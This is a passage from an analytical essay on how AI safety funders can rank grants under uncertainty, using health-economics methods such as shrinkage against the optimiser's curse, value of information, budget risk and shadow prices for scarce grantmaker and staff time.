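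Division isn't linear, so the average ratio depends on whether the analyst divides cost by benefit or benefit by cost. The project in the example costs $0.5M or $4.5M per point. The average of these figures is $2.5M per point, which equals 0.4 points per $1M, but averaging the points per $1M gave 1.11. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, compared the two methods health economists were using, the average of the ratios and the ratio of the averages. They showed that the ratio of the averages follows from the theory of cost-effectiveness analysis, while the average of the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices.

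Cost per point gave the right answer here because only the cost was uncertain, but it can be badly wrong when the benefit is uncertain. Lorenzo's *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a programme that costs $10,000 and saves 1, 100 or 199 lives, with equal probability. It saves 100 lives on average, or one for every $100. But Guesstimate, an online tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, averages the cost per life in each outcome ($10,000, $100 and $50) and gives about $3,400. Lorenzo found the same mistake in three published estimates, and correcting one changed its result by an order of magnitude. The same effect produced the mean of $94 billion per basis point in Sempere's research benchmark.

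Lorenzo first recommended dividing the average cost by the average effect, then changed the post when commenters argued that donors usually give a fixed sum. Suppose a treatment saves one life and is equally likely to cost $10, $1,000 or $1,990. A donor who spends $6,000 on it saves 600, 6 or 3 lives, for an average of 203 lives, or about $30 per life. The average cost of $1,000 per life applies only to a donor who has promised to save one life at any price.

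In both cases, the funder should divide the expected benefit of its commitment by the expected cost. If it promises to finish the project that costs $5M or $45M, it gets 10 points for an expected $25M, so the ratio is 0.4 points per $1M. If it can instead spend exactly $10M and buy points at whichever price applies, it gets either 20 points or 2.2. That averages 11.1 points, so the ratio is 1.11 and the net benefit is 11.1 − 4 = 7.1 points. Most AI safety projects resemble the first case, because a half-built institute is worth little and a funder can't run the same policy campaign hundreds of times.

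### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the best project from a list of estimates creates another error. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the project at the top probably got there partly by luck, so it is probably overrated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper. *Optimizer's curse*, a forum entry, reproduces their simplest example. Three options are each worth zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average shortfall is about 2.

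The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that, with three options, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. The chance of picking the best option is 33% when the true values are equal, 73% when they are one standard deviation apart, and 98% when they are three apart.

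In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician who studied a similar problem in 2007 stresses that the optimiser expects too much from its decisions, but the decisions themselves aren't bad. This is true when all the estimates are equally reliable and the funder only has to choose between the listed projects. But the funder also has to compare the winner with the bar, and a project with an estimated ratio of 0.5 may really be below 0.4.

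The order itself becomes unreliable when some estimates are much less certain than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* gives the example of AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people, because the value of the research is far more uncertain. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this kind of comparison:

1. The true effect of each of 30 projects came from the same normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1M.
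2. Half of the projects were "grounded", with errors in their estimates that had a standard deviation of 50 lives. The other half were "speculative", with errors four times as large.
3. In each of 10,000 runs, the funder chose the project with the highest estimate.

The funder chose a speculative project 93% of the time, and when choosing between the best-looking project of each type, it was wrong about 70% of the time. Ignoring speculative projects and choosing the best-looking grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives. The speculative projects were just as good on average, but their estimates contained much less information about which ones were good.

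Errors in cost distort ratios most when the cost is small. A project that yields 0.5 points and really costs $1M has a ratio of 0.5. If the funder underestimates the cost by $0.8M, the ratio appears to be 2.5, the best on the list, while an overestimate of the same size only lowers it to 0.28. A long list of small projects with uncertain costs will therefore have some greatly overrated ones at the top. The same errors move the project's net benefit from 0.1 points to 0.42 or −0.22, which hardly affects its place among the larger projects.

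Ranking by net benefit has the opposite weakness, because it overrates large projects with uncertain benefits. If the funder overestimates every benefit by 30%, the fellowship's net benefit rises by 3 points and the institute's by 31.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, which is what the funder would have guessed before looking at the particular project. This is called shrinking the estimate:

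new estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior,

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²).

A less reliable estimate gets a lower weight *w*. In titotal's simulation, the grounded projects had a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 and the speculative ones 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2. After this correction, the funder picked a grounded project 90% of the time and chose the right type of project 75% of the time.

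Shrinking can change both lists in the AI safety example. Suppose the prior is 0.4 points per $1M, the return on open-ended grants, and true ratios vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. The evaluations group and the policy group have long records, so the errors in their ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1. The fellowship's value depends on careers that have hardly begun, and the institute is new, so the errors in their ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4.

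| Project | Estimated ratio | Weight | Shrunk ratio | Place by ratio | Net benefit before (points) | Net benefit after (points) | Place by net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 3 | 6 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Evaluations group | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1 | 16 | 12.8 | 1 |
| Policy group | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2 | 9 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Alignment institute | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 4 | 40 | 8 | 2 |

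The fellowship was first by ratio and the institute first by net benefit, but the evaluations group now ranks first by both. All four projects still exceed the funding bar because the prior equals that bar. If the funder thought the typical project yielded only 0.2 points per $1M, the fellowship's ratio would shrink to 0.36 and the institute's to 0.29, and neither would be worth funding.

The correction depends on how much errors vary relative to true effects, and nobody has those numbers. As titotal notes, a funder never sees a project's true effect, so it can't easily tell real differences between projects from errors. If speculative projects have errors four times as large, but their true effects also vary four times as much, they deserve the same weight as grounded ones. Many AI safety funders believe that a few projects are worth far more than the rest, and the curse is weaker if true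 effects have such a long tail. It is also weaker when projects share the same mistaken assumptions, because shared errors don't change the ranking.

GiveWell doesn't correct for the curse explicitly because it thinks its close scrutiny of top charities already reduces it. It does multiply the estimated effect of deworming on incomes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from one experiment. titotal doubts that scrutiny is enough, since even equal scrutiny leaves some charities far more uncertain than others. AI safety funders have no trials to rely on, so they would have to choose both the prior and the weights by judgement. Even a rough correction is better than trusting a guess about a new institute as much as ten years of results.

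### Pilots and the value of information

Suppose the institute has a 20% chance of yielding 520 points and an 80% chance of yielding nothing. Its expected benefit is still 104 points and its expected net benefit still 40. A $10M pilot would show in advance whether the institute will succeed, and the funder would build it only after a good result.

| Plan | Expected cost ($M) | Expected benefit (points) | Ratio | Expected net benefit (points) |
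|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Institute without a pilot | 160 | 104 | 0.65 | 40 |
| Pilot, then institute if the result is good | 10 + 0.2 × 160 = 42 | 104 | 2.48 | 87.2 |

The pilot has no direct benefit, so on its own it ranks last by both ratio and net benefit. Its value appears only when the funder compares whole plans, including the decisions that follow the result. The plan to run the pilot and build the institute only if the result is good then ranks first under both rules.

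Health economists call the gain from removing all uncertainty before a decision the expected value of perfect information. It is the expected net benefit of choosing after learning the outcome, minus the expected net benefit of the best choice made now. With perfect information, the funder has a 20% chance of gaining 520 − 64 = 456 points and otherwise gains nothing, for an average of 91.2. Without it, the funder gains an average of 40. The difference of 51.2 points is the expected loss from spending money on a project that fails instead of on other grants (0.8 × 160 × 0.4). At the bar, 51.2 points are worth $128M, so the funder should pay up to that much for perfect information.

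The value of information therefore grows with the amount of money at risk. If the fellowship had a 20% chance of 50 points and otherwise yielded nothing, a perfect pilot would save at most 0.8 × 10 × 0.4 = 3.2 points. A $10M pilot costs 4 points, so it would not be worth running.

These results assume that the pilot is always right and that waiting for it costs nothing. Suppose instead that it gives the correct answer 80% of the time, whether the institute would succeed or fail. A good result now comes up 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and half of the good results are false alarms. The expected net benefit of the plan is

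0.16 × 520 − 0.32 × 64 − 4 = 58.7 points.

The pilot is still worth running, but it has lost more than half of its advantage. Below about 67% accuracy, the funder does better to build the institute straight away. Below 64%, even a bad result wouldn't change the funder's decision, so even a free pilot would be worthless. This is a serious concern for projects with high fixed costs, because a small institute's poor results are weak evidence of how a large one would perform.

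Delay matters less in this example. If a perfect pilot takes a year, and the institute's benefit falls by a fraction *d* because AI systems advance in the meantime, the expected net benefit is 87.2 − 104*d*. The pilot is worth running as long as *d* is below 45%. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years might think *d* is higher than that.

All these figures assume that any money saved earns 0.4 points per $1M. If the budget is fixed and projects are indivisible, the savings may do more good than that. With $200M and no pilot, the best plan is to fund the institute and the evaluations group, for an expected 136 points. A perfect pilot leaves $190M. After a good result, the funder pays for the institute and the policy group and gets 541 points. After a bad one, it pays for the three small projects and $110M of grants, for a total of 107 points. The average is 0.2 × 541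 + 0.8 × 107 = 193.8 points, a gain of 57.8. The standard calculation gives a gain of only 47.2 because it ignores the small projects that the institute had crowded out.

McKenna and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a model of a health service with three programmes, where information about one treatment could change the decision about an unrelated one. They measured the value of information by asking how much of its budget the health service should give up for it. With a £12M budget, the service could produce 4,863 units of health using existing evidence and 5,067 using perfect evidence. Perfect evidence would have let it produce 4,863 units for £10.9M, so it was worth £1.1M, or 9% of the budget. Information was worth little when the budget was very small, because the service could afford hardly any treatment whatever it learned. In their example, information was worth nothing once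 the service could afford the most effective treatment for everyone.

### Uncertain costs under a fixed budget

Expected net benefit gives equal weight to a $20M overrun and a $20M saving, as if the funder could borrow or lend at the funding bar. A funder with a fixed budget may have to cancel another project to cover an overrun.

Sendi and Al dealt with this by maximising expected health while keeping the chance of overspending to 5% or less. They also subtracted one unit of health for every $10 overspent, to represent what that money would have achieved elsewhere. Their example had three groups of 1,000 patients and eleven treatments whose costs and effects varied from patient to patient. Ordinary optimisation software can't solve such a problem, so they used a program that simulated thousands of possible outcomes for each plan and generated new plans from the most successful ones.

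McKenna and colleagues object that the 5% limit is arbitrary and that the analyst has to choose the penalty in advance. A limit of 0% could force a health service to provide no care if treatment costs have no upper bound. They prefer a two-stage method, in which the decision maker first commits to a plan and then, once the actual costs are known, cancels whatever does the least good until the plan fits the budget. The penalty for overspending is then the benefit lost from the cancelled work.

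In the AI safety example, suppose the institute is certain to yield 104 points but is equally likely to cost $140M or $180M. The funder has $200M, and its best plan depends on what it can do about an overrun.

| Budget rule | Plan | Points if the institute costs $140M | Points if it costs $180M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else covers overruns and takes back savings, at 0.4 points per $1M | Institute, evaluations group | 144 | 128 | 136 |
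| No overspending and no changes to the plan | Institute, fellowship, $10M of grants | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| No overspending, but the funder can cancel projects | Institute, evaluations group | 136 | 104 | 120 |
| No overspending, but the funder can cancel projects | Institute, evaluations group, fellowship, $10M of grants | 150 | 118 | 134 |

The first row is the assumption behind expected net benefit. In the second, the funder has to budget for the worst case, so $40M goes unspent whenever the institute is cheap. Sendi and Al's 5% limit would lead to the same plan. The last two rows have the same budget rule, but the better plan has an expected cost of $220M, $20M over the budget. The funder can pay for everything if the institute is cheap, and cancels the evaluations group if it is expensive.

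McKenna and colleagues also found that planning to overspend can be the best policy. With a strict budget of £12M, their health service did best by planning to spend £13.1M and then cutting back as needed. They conclude that no simple rule identifies the best plan in advance, because the best plan depends on when costs become known and what the decision maker can still cancel. As a general guide, a funder with a strict budget should demand a return well above the bar before committing to a project with uncertain costs, especially if it can't withdraw later.

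The table leaves out the harm done by cancelling a grant. The evaluations group may have hired staff and turned down other donors before the funder withdraws. A funder who plans to overspend should therefore tell some grantees that their money is provisional, or find out what the institute will cost before making any other promises.

Computer scientists have studied how much a decision maker gains by waiting in this way. In the stochastic knapsack problem, each item has a known value and an uncertain size, and the packer learns its size only after putting it in. Brian Dean, Michel Goemans and Jan Vondrák compared a packer who fixes the order in advance with one who looks at the remaining space before choosing each item. If the packer loses only the value of the item that doesn't fit, the best fixed order achieves at least a quarter of the value of the best flexible plan.

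*Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) mainly studies a harsher version, in which the packer loses everything if the items don't fit. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that checking the space used so far just once can raise the expected value by up to 69% over the best fixed plan. Unlimited checks can at least double the expected value in some cases, but never raise it to more than about 8.5 times that of the best fixed plan. These are worst-case limits. Most grant programmes are closer to the milder version, but an organisation that runs out of money and closes may lose most of its past work. In the invented example, learning the institute's cost before choosing the other projects raises the total by 14%, from 118 points to 134.

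### Several attempts at the same goal

When two projects pursue the same goal, the funder can't add their expected benefits. Suppose a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems is worth 100 points, and two teams each have an independent 30% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. The first team adds 30 points in expectation, but the second adds only 21, because in 9% of cases both succeed and the second success is redundant.

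If each team costs $40M, the first has a ratio of 0.75 and a net benefit of 30 − 16 = 14 points. The second has a ratio of 0.53 and a net benefit of 5 points. A third would add 14.7 points, 1.3 short of the 16 needed to meet the bar, so the funder should stop at two. Someone who assessed the teams separately would give all three a ratio of 0.75, rank them above the policy group, and expect 90 points instead of 66.

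Correlation changes the value of the second team. If both teams depend on the same doubtful theory of how AI systems work, they will tend to succeed or fail together. With two 30% chances and a correlation of ρ between them, the second team adds

21 × (1 − ρ) points.

At a correlation of 0.5, the second team adds 10.5 points, less than the 16 that the same money would add if spent on grants. At a correlation of 1, it adds nothing. At a bar of 0.4, it is worth funding only if the correlation is below about 0.24. If the correlation is negative, perhaps because one approach works only if the other's main assumption is false, the second team can add as much as the full 30 points.

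A funder may therefore do better with a weaker team that tries something different. A team with a 25% chance that is independent of the first adds 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 points, while one with a 30% chance and a correlation of 0.5 adds 10.5. A funder who scores each application separately will miss this under either rule. The funder has to estimate what each project would add to those already chosen, and rank the remaining projects again after each choice. This can still miss the best set when projects are large, so comparing whole combinations is safer when the list is short.

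Other projects are worth more together than separately. A method for detecting deception may be useless until a policy group persuades developers to adopt it. If each project has a 50% chance of success and both are necessary, either one alone is worth nothing, while the pair is worth 25 of the 100 points. A funder who adds projects one at a time would reject both.

If the projects have separate goals and their benefits add up, correlation doesn't affect the expected total. It makes the total more variable, but that matters only to a risk-averse funder.

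### Risk aversion

Many people would choose a certain 104 points over a 20% chance of 520, even though the averages are equal. Acceptability curves, a common tool in health economics, can encourage this kind of caution. They show the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at each possible threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the institute would have a 20% chance of being cost-effective, while a project certain to gain 1 point would have a 100% chance. A funder who required an 80% chance would reject the institute and give up 40 points on average.

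Sendi suggests another measure from finance, the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's extra return by how much that return varies. It penalises projects like the institute heavily. It also gives an extremely high score to any project that is almost certain to beat the bar, however small the gain. Sendi and Al considered a decision maker, such as an insurer, who might accept lower average health in exchange for less variation. They used a model to find the plan with the least variation that still produced an acceptable average.

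The main argument against risk aversion in AI safety is that benefit is already measured as a reduction in the probability of catastrophe. If a point is a tenth of a basis point, a 20% chance of 520 points is a 20% chance of reducing that probability by 0.52 percentage points. This leaves humanity with the same overall chance of catastrophe as a certain reduction of 0.104 percentage points, so someone who only wants to prevent the catastrophe has no reason to prefer the certain reduction. A funder who turns down the institute for safer grants gives up 40 points, which makes a catastrophe 0.04 percentage points more likely.

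Having many funders also weakens the case for caution. McKenna and colleagues assume that a government can be neutral about overspending by any one health service because it spreads the risk over all its taxpayers. Similarly, if ten donors each back a different institute with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is about 11%. That chance is much higher if all ten institutes depend on the same theory.

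There are still reasons to be cautious about risky projects, but the funder can include most of them in the expected benefit:

- **Diminishing value.** If the points measure years of research work instead of reductions in risk, the last 100 years may add much less than the first 100, so a 20% chance of 520 is worth less than a certain 104.
- **Unreliable estimates.** A long shot is usually harder to assess than a proven project. Shrinking the estimate deals with this directly, and only as much as the uncertainty justifies.
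- **Damage to the funder.** A spectacular failure may drive away donors or discredit the field. That loss belongs in the calculation as a harm, weighted by its probability.

Adding a general penalty for risk to these adjustments would count the same problems twice. The remaining reason to avoid risk is that some donors want to be fairly sure their own money did some good, even if a riskier gift would do more good on average. No calculation can refute that preference, and it is reasonable, but it puts the donor's own record ahead of reducing the risk that everyone else faces.

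Diversification sometimes reduces risk less than it does for an investor. Sendi found that spreading a health budget over more programmes stops helping once the budget covers their expected costs. With a budget that large, the health service can pay for one programme's overrun with another's savings, however it divided the money at the start. AI safety funders can do the same with uncertain costs, but not with uncertain benefits, because they can't transfer results from a successful project to a failed one.

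Running a pilot is often a better response to risk than choosing a safer project. Without a pilot, the funder has an 80% chance of wasting $160M on the institute. A perfectly accurate pilot would reduce that loss to $10M and more than double the expected net benefit.

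## Limits other than money

Ranking by benefit per dollar is useful only if money is what the funder runs out of. A funder with plenty of money may instead run out of grantmaker time, the hours its staff spend investigating proposals, negotiating budgets and following up. Suppose the funder has 800 hours of grantmaker time, more money than it can spend, and no other use for the money.

| Project | Hours needed | Benefit (points) | Points per $1M | Points per 100 hours |
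|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 300 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations group | 300 | 32 | 0.8 | 10.7 |
| Policy group | 400 | 21 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| Alignment institute | 500 | 104 | 0.65 | 20.8 |

The institute now ranks first and the fellowship last. The institute and the evaluations group take exactly 800 hours and yield 136 points, the most the funder can get. A funder who starts with the best return per dollar picks the fellowship and the evaluations group. This yields 42 points and leaves 200 hours, too few for anything else.

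### A price for each scarce resource

Money usually has some other use, even for a rich funder. If the open-ended grants need no staff time, leftover money can still go to them, and the institute's $160M costs the funder 64 points. Money and time are then both scarce, and each has its own shadow price. If λ is the price of $1M, as before, and μ is the price of an hour, a project with benefit b that costs c and takes h hours is worth

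b − λc − μh.

When several resources are scarce, the funder subtracts shadow price × use for each one. This formula comes from the Lagrangian for ordinary net benefit, with an added term for unused hours. A resource that doesn't run out has a shadow price of zero, so a funder with idle staff can go back to subtracting only the term for money.

At 0.4 points per $1M and 0.03 points per hour, the charges are as follows.

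| Project | Benefit | Charge for money | Charge for time | Benefit minus both charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 10 | 4 | 9 | −3 |
| Evaluations group | 32 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Policy group | 21 | 12 | 12 | −3 |
| Alignment institute | 104 | 64 | 15 | 25 |

The funder pays for the two projects with positive totals, and together they use all 800 hours. Valuing an hour at anywhere between about 0.023 and 0.053 points leads to the same choice.

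Neither points per dollar nor points per hour can replace this calculation, because each leaves out the other resource. To combine money and hours in one denominator, the funder must convert hours into dollars, which requires knowing how many points each is worth. Here an hour is worth 0.03 ÷ 0.4 = $0.075M, or $75,000. The fellowship's full cost is therefore 10 + 22.5 = $32.5M, and its ratio is 0.31 points per million dollars, below the bar of 0.4.

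The net-benefit rule is exactly right when every project takes the same number of hours and the funder has enough money for all the projects it has time to handle. If it can handle two, it should pick the two with the largest net benefits, whatever their ratios. Real grants are often close to this, because a grant sixteen times as large rarely takes sixteen times as long to investigate. A funder short of staff therefore has good reason to prefer large projects, even if their returns per dollar are lower.

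Putting a price on time can still fail when projects are indivisible. With 1,100 hours, the best plan adds the fellowship to the institute and the evaluations group, because the policy group needs 400 hours and only 300 remain. But at a bar of 0.4, the policy group has a higher net benefit per hour than the fellowship, so no price of time admits the fellowship and excludes the policy group. Dynamic programming finds the best plan if its table covers every combination of budget and hours. For fifty projects, 1,000 steps of budget and 100 steps of time, that takes 5 million comparisons, which is trivial for a computer.

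### Health systems short of staff

Health economists usually treat the budget as the only limit because they assume a health system can remove other shortages in the long run. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* (van Baal, Morton and Severens, 2018) argues that some persist. Training doctors and nurses takes years, poor countries can't match the wages their staff could earn abroad, and a manager making decisions this year has to work with the staff available.

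In the paper's main example, a health authority has $2M for knee operations, each of which yields 1 QALY. Traditional surgery costs $10,000, including $8,000 for staff. Robotic surgery costs $20,000, including $5,000 for staff. With enough doctors, the authority would buy 200 traditional operations, but a shortage of doctors limits its spending on staff to $1M.

- **Most QALYs per dollar.** The authority buys only traditional surgery. The staff limit stops it at 125 operations, with $750,000 unspent.
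- **Most QALYs per dollar of staff spending.** It buys only robot surgery, and the budget runs out after 100 operations.
- **The best mixture.** It buys about 91 traditional and 55 robot operations, a total of 145, which uses up both limits.

With two limits, the best divisible plan can leave two projects partly funded instead of one.

Adding $100,000 to the budget without changing the staff limit produces 2.7 more QALYs, while raising the staff limit by $100,000 without adding to the budget produces 9.1. Raising the staff limit by a dollar is therefore worth 10/3 times as much as adding a dollar to the budget. Since a dollar spent on staff counts against both limits, van Baal and colleagues' rule multiplies staff costs by 1 + 10/3 = 4.33 before calculating the cost per QALY. Traditional surgery then costs 2,000 + 4.33 × 8,000 = $36,667 per QALY. Robot surgery costs the same, as it must if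 the best plan uses both, and this figure becomes the threshold for new treatments.

Suppose a more advanced robot costs $25,000 per operation but needs only $1,000 of staff time. Its plain cost per QALY is the highest of the three, but its adjusted cost is 24,000 + 4.33 × 1,000 = $28,333, well under the threshold. If the authority replaces the old robot with the new one and recalculates the best mixture, the total rises from 145 operations to 153.

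Getting the prices from real data is harder. Van Baal and colleagues applied their rule to a study of eye care in Zambia, where almost 100 patients who needed cataract surgery did not get it, partly for lack of staff. Cataract surgery cost $369 per QALY, and correcting refractive errors, such as short sight, cost $632. They estimated staff costs at roughly $20 per patient for cataract surgery and $10 for refractive errors, or $55.6 and $52.6 per QALY. Dividing the difference in total cost per QALY by the difference in staff cost per QALY gives a relative price of staff of about 90. Both services then have an adjusted cost of $5,355 per QALY, far above the original study's threshold of $1,160.

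That result depends on a difference of $3 between two rough estimates. If staff cost $9 per patient for refractive correction instead of $10, the adjusted cost falls to about $2,150. At $11, the relative price is negative and the method fails. The estimate of the health lost to the shortage is more robust. Without the shortage, the same money would have bought 41 QALYs instead of 35.5.

When there is too little data to estimate the prices, van Baal and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a treatment needing a lot of scarce staff shouldn't be approved automatically, even if it passes the usual test. A treatment that fails may still be attractive if it needs few of them. They also criticise studies of "task shifting", which moves work from doctors to less specialised staff. In these studies, task shifting tends to pass only if it saves money without harming health. If doctors are scarce,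 the time it frees for them is also valuable, so the test should be more lenient.

*Using economic analysis to inform health resource allocation* (Rao, Nkhoma and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure the value of staff time across Malawi's whole health system. It uses a model to choose the best package from 141 treatments, with limits on drug spending and on several kinds of staff. The best package contained 39 treatments and used all of the doctors' and clinical officers' time but not all of the drug money. Without the staff limits, the best package contained 59 treatments and prevented 55.1 million DALYs instead of 51.7 million. (A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.) An extra $1,000 of doctors' or clinical officers' time prevented about 275 DALYs.

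A price like this is reliable only for small changes. She, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Health impacts of expanding the health workforce across cadres*, simulated 33 ways of dividing Malawi's extra staff money over ten years. Spending it all on clinical staff, the group that includes doctors and clinical officers, led to 3.3% more DALYs than keeping the existing division. The best division gave 43% to clinical staff, 37% to nurses and midwives and 14% to pharmacy staff, and led to 3.9% fewer DALYs than the existing one. Patients need several kinds of staff, so hiring only one kind soon makes another the bottleneck.

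### Are grantmakers the bottleneck?

In a May 2026 forum post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who manages a team of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, argued that staff are scarce. He expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30M in the first year, and plausibly more than $100M. When Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. The most time-consuming work is creating new organisations, which means identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping them start. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls for proposals to make time for this.

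Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, had made a similar argument in March after leaving Coefficient Giving. Hazell's quick estimate was that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time. Coefficient Giving regularly rejected or delayed proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

Muehlhauser's figures imply that a hire moves $15,000 to $50,000 per hour over a 2,000-hour year. The value of the hour is smaller, because the money would have done some good anyway. If the money would otherwise be spent a year later and buy 10% less, a hire who moves $30M adds the equivalent of $3M. If it would otherwise arrive too late to matter, the hire adds nearly the full $30M. In either case, the funder should rank proposals by net benefit per hour of staff time.

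The blogger Scott Alexander, who has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that time was so scarce. He named five organisations that could each use another $10M: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund's part-time recommenders move millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. If that works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

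Muehlhauser replied that an organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons:

- It may want money from other funders, so that it depends less on Coefficient Giving.
- It may have room for more money that Coefficient Giving hasn't had time to check.
- It may be waiting in the queue for a renewal.
- Its extra spending may do some good, but not enough to pass Coefficient Giving's bar.

Muehlhauser added that most of the new hires' time would go to strategy and to creating organisations, which takes far longer than judging applications.

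The reply about the bar matters most for the choice of measure. If money had no better use now or later, any grant that did some good and took almost no time would be worth making. Turning one down because its return is too low implies that the money has a better use. Coefficient Giving therefore needs to account for both money and time rather than rank grants by benefit per hour alone. Alexander's five top-ups resemble the open-ended grants in the invented example, because they use a lot of money and little time. If they clear the bar, they should be funded first, and an hour of a grantmaker's time is worth only the good it adds beyond them.

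The Survival and Flourishing Fund's later results give Alexander some support. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), twelve part-time recommenders directed about $53M in the fund's 2026 main round, not counting the simulated recommender's share. Even if each of them spent 100 hours, more than three times what the fund asked for, they directed about $44,000 per hour of work, near the top of Muehlhauser's range. But they were choosing among applicants, many of whom already had other funders, and the figure doesn't measure how good their choices were.

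Marcus Abramovitch, who also makes grants, extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 full-time workers in AI safety and assumed about 50 grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. If a typical organisation has ten people, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to look after. Many grants are renewals that need little review, and many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants.

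A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the important comparison was with the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Much of the work of cb's team brings in such people. Abramovitch was not convinced, and suggested that if there is more money than good projects, some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

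Twenty-eight is an average, whereas the shadow price of grantmakers' time depends on what an extra hour would achieve. Grantmakers could have few grantees each and still be the bottleneck, if their extra hours would create good new organisations. If those hours would achieve little, the scarce resource is people who can do the work, and the funder should rank projects by benefit per worker, after subtracting the cost of the money spent. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, pointed out that the choice between these views depends on how often attempts to create organisations succeed, and had seen no evidence strong enough to justify confidence. Hazell and Muehlhauser both report successes, but many of Hazell's best examples are confidential, and estimating a success rate also requires counting the failures.

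The shortage may also be of managers in particular, rather than grantmakers in general. Coefficient Giving told rejected applicants that it had received more than 1,500 applications for the advertised roles, which included some in biosecurity. Muehlhauser said that hiring rounds often end with too few people above the bar, and that managers' time is also scarce. By November, Manifund counted 43 grant staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, compared with about 30 in a summer edition of the bulletin. In September Coefficient Giving still called staff time the main limit on its work, yet its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October. It may have finished a hiring round, or it may have needed more managers before it could hire anyone else. In the second case, managers' time is the scarce resource, and ranking by junior grantmakers' time would be misleading.

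A funder can also reduce the hours each grant takes. Coefficient Giving now usually requires only one approval besides the lead investigator's, and it approved $10M for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Hazell thinks investigations across the field are less rigorous than they were a year ago. Part-time grantmakers can supply hours too. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for giving them money because many people already know a few good projects, which makes their first hours unusually productive, so their first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000.

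### Researchers and founders

Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders*, in late 2025, that training programmes and founders are the main limits on the field's growth. Applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, but the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. Kidd wanted the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but at the slower rate it would be only about six times larger.

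One critic replied that growth attracts people who learn to pass the selection process without caring about the problem. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd said technical ability had risen throughout. The critic thought the typical participant had become less useful, because many couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. If so, the scarce resource is good judgement about which problems matter, and the number of researchers is a poor denominator.

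A shortage of researchers mostly affects projects that recruit from other safety groups. Suppose the alignment institute hires 80 researchers, each of whom would otherwise have done safety work worth 0.5 points more than their salary could buy elsewhere. The institute then displaces 40 points of other safety work, which cancels its net benefit at a bar of 0.4. If half of the researchers come from outside the field, it keeps 20 points. The fellowship supplies researchers, so the same adjustment would raise its net benefit. The funder shouldn't add this credit if the fellowship's 10 points already include the work its trainees will do.

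In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. It describes top talent as the bottleneck and offers a bounty for referring successful founders. Money and staff time can therefore both produce founders, as Muehlhauser also noted, and this limits how much a founder can be worth. If 500 hours of searching reliably finds one, and an hour is worth 0.03 points, a founder is worth at most 15 points. The limit disappears if searching often fails, which is the question Scher raised.

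### Calendar time

Another reason to spend quickly, according to Coefficient Giving, is that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Suppose an institute starts with 10 researchers and can at most double its staff each year. Over three years it gets 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 researcher-years, compared with 240 if it could start with 80 researchers. If it starts one year earlier, it gets 150 by the same date. No amount of extra money in the third year can make up the difference.

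Organisations grow at different rates, so the funder has to ask each applicant how fast it can grow. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and makes small grants, grew from 6 staff to 20 in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year, according to Manifund. A research group that needs experienced scientists may grow much more slowly.

Projects compete for money and staff hours but not for calendar time. The fellowship and the institute can run in the same year, so the funder doesn't need to ration time between them or subtract anything for the time each one uses. The funder should instead estimate how much each project can achieve before the date that matters, and use that as its benefit. Limits on how fast a project can grow also cap how much money it can use each year, much as the yearly spending limits did in Epstein and colleagues' study of the health service.

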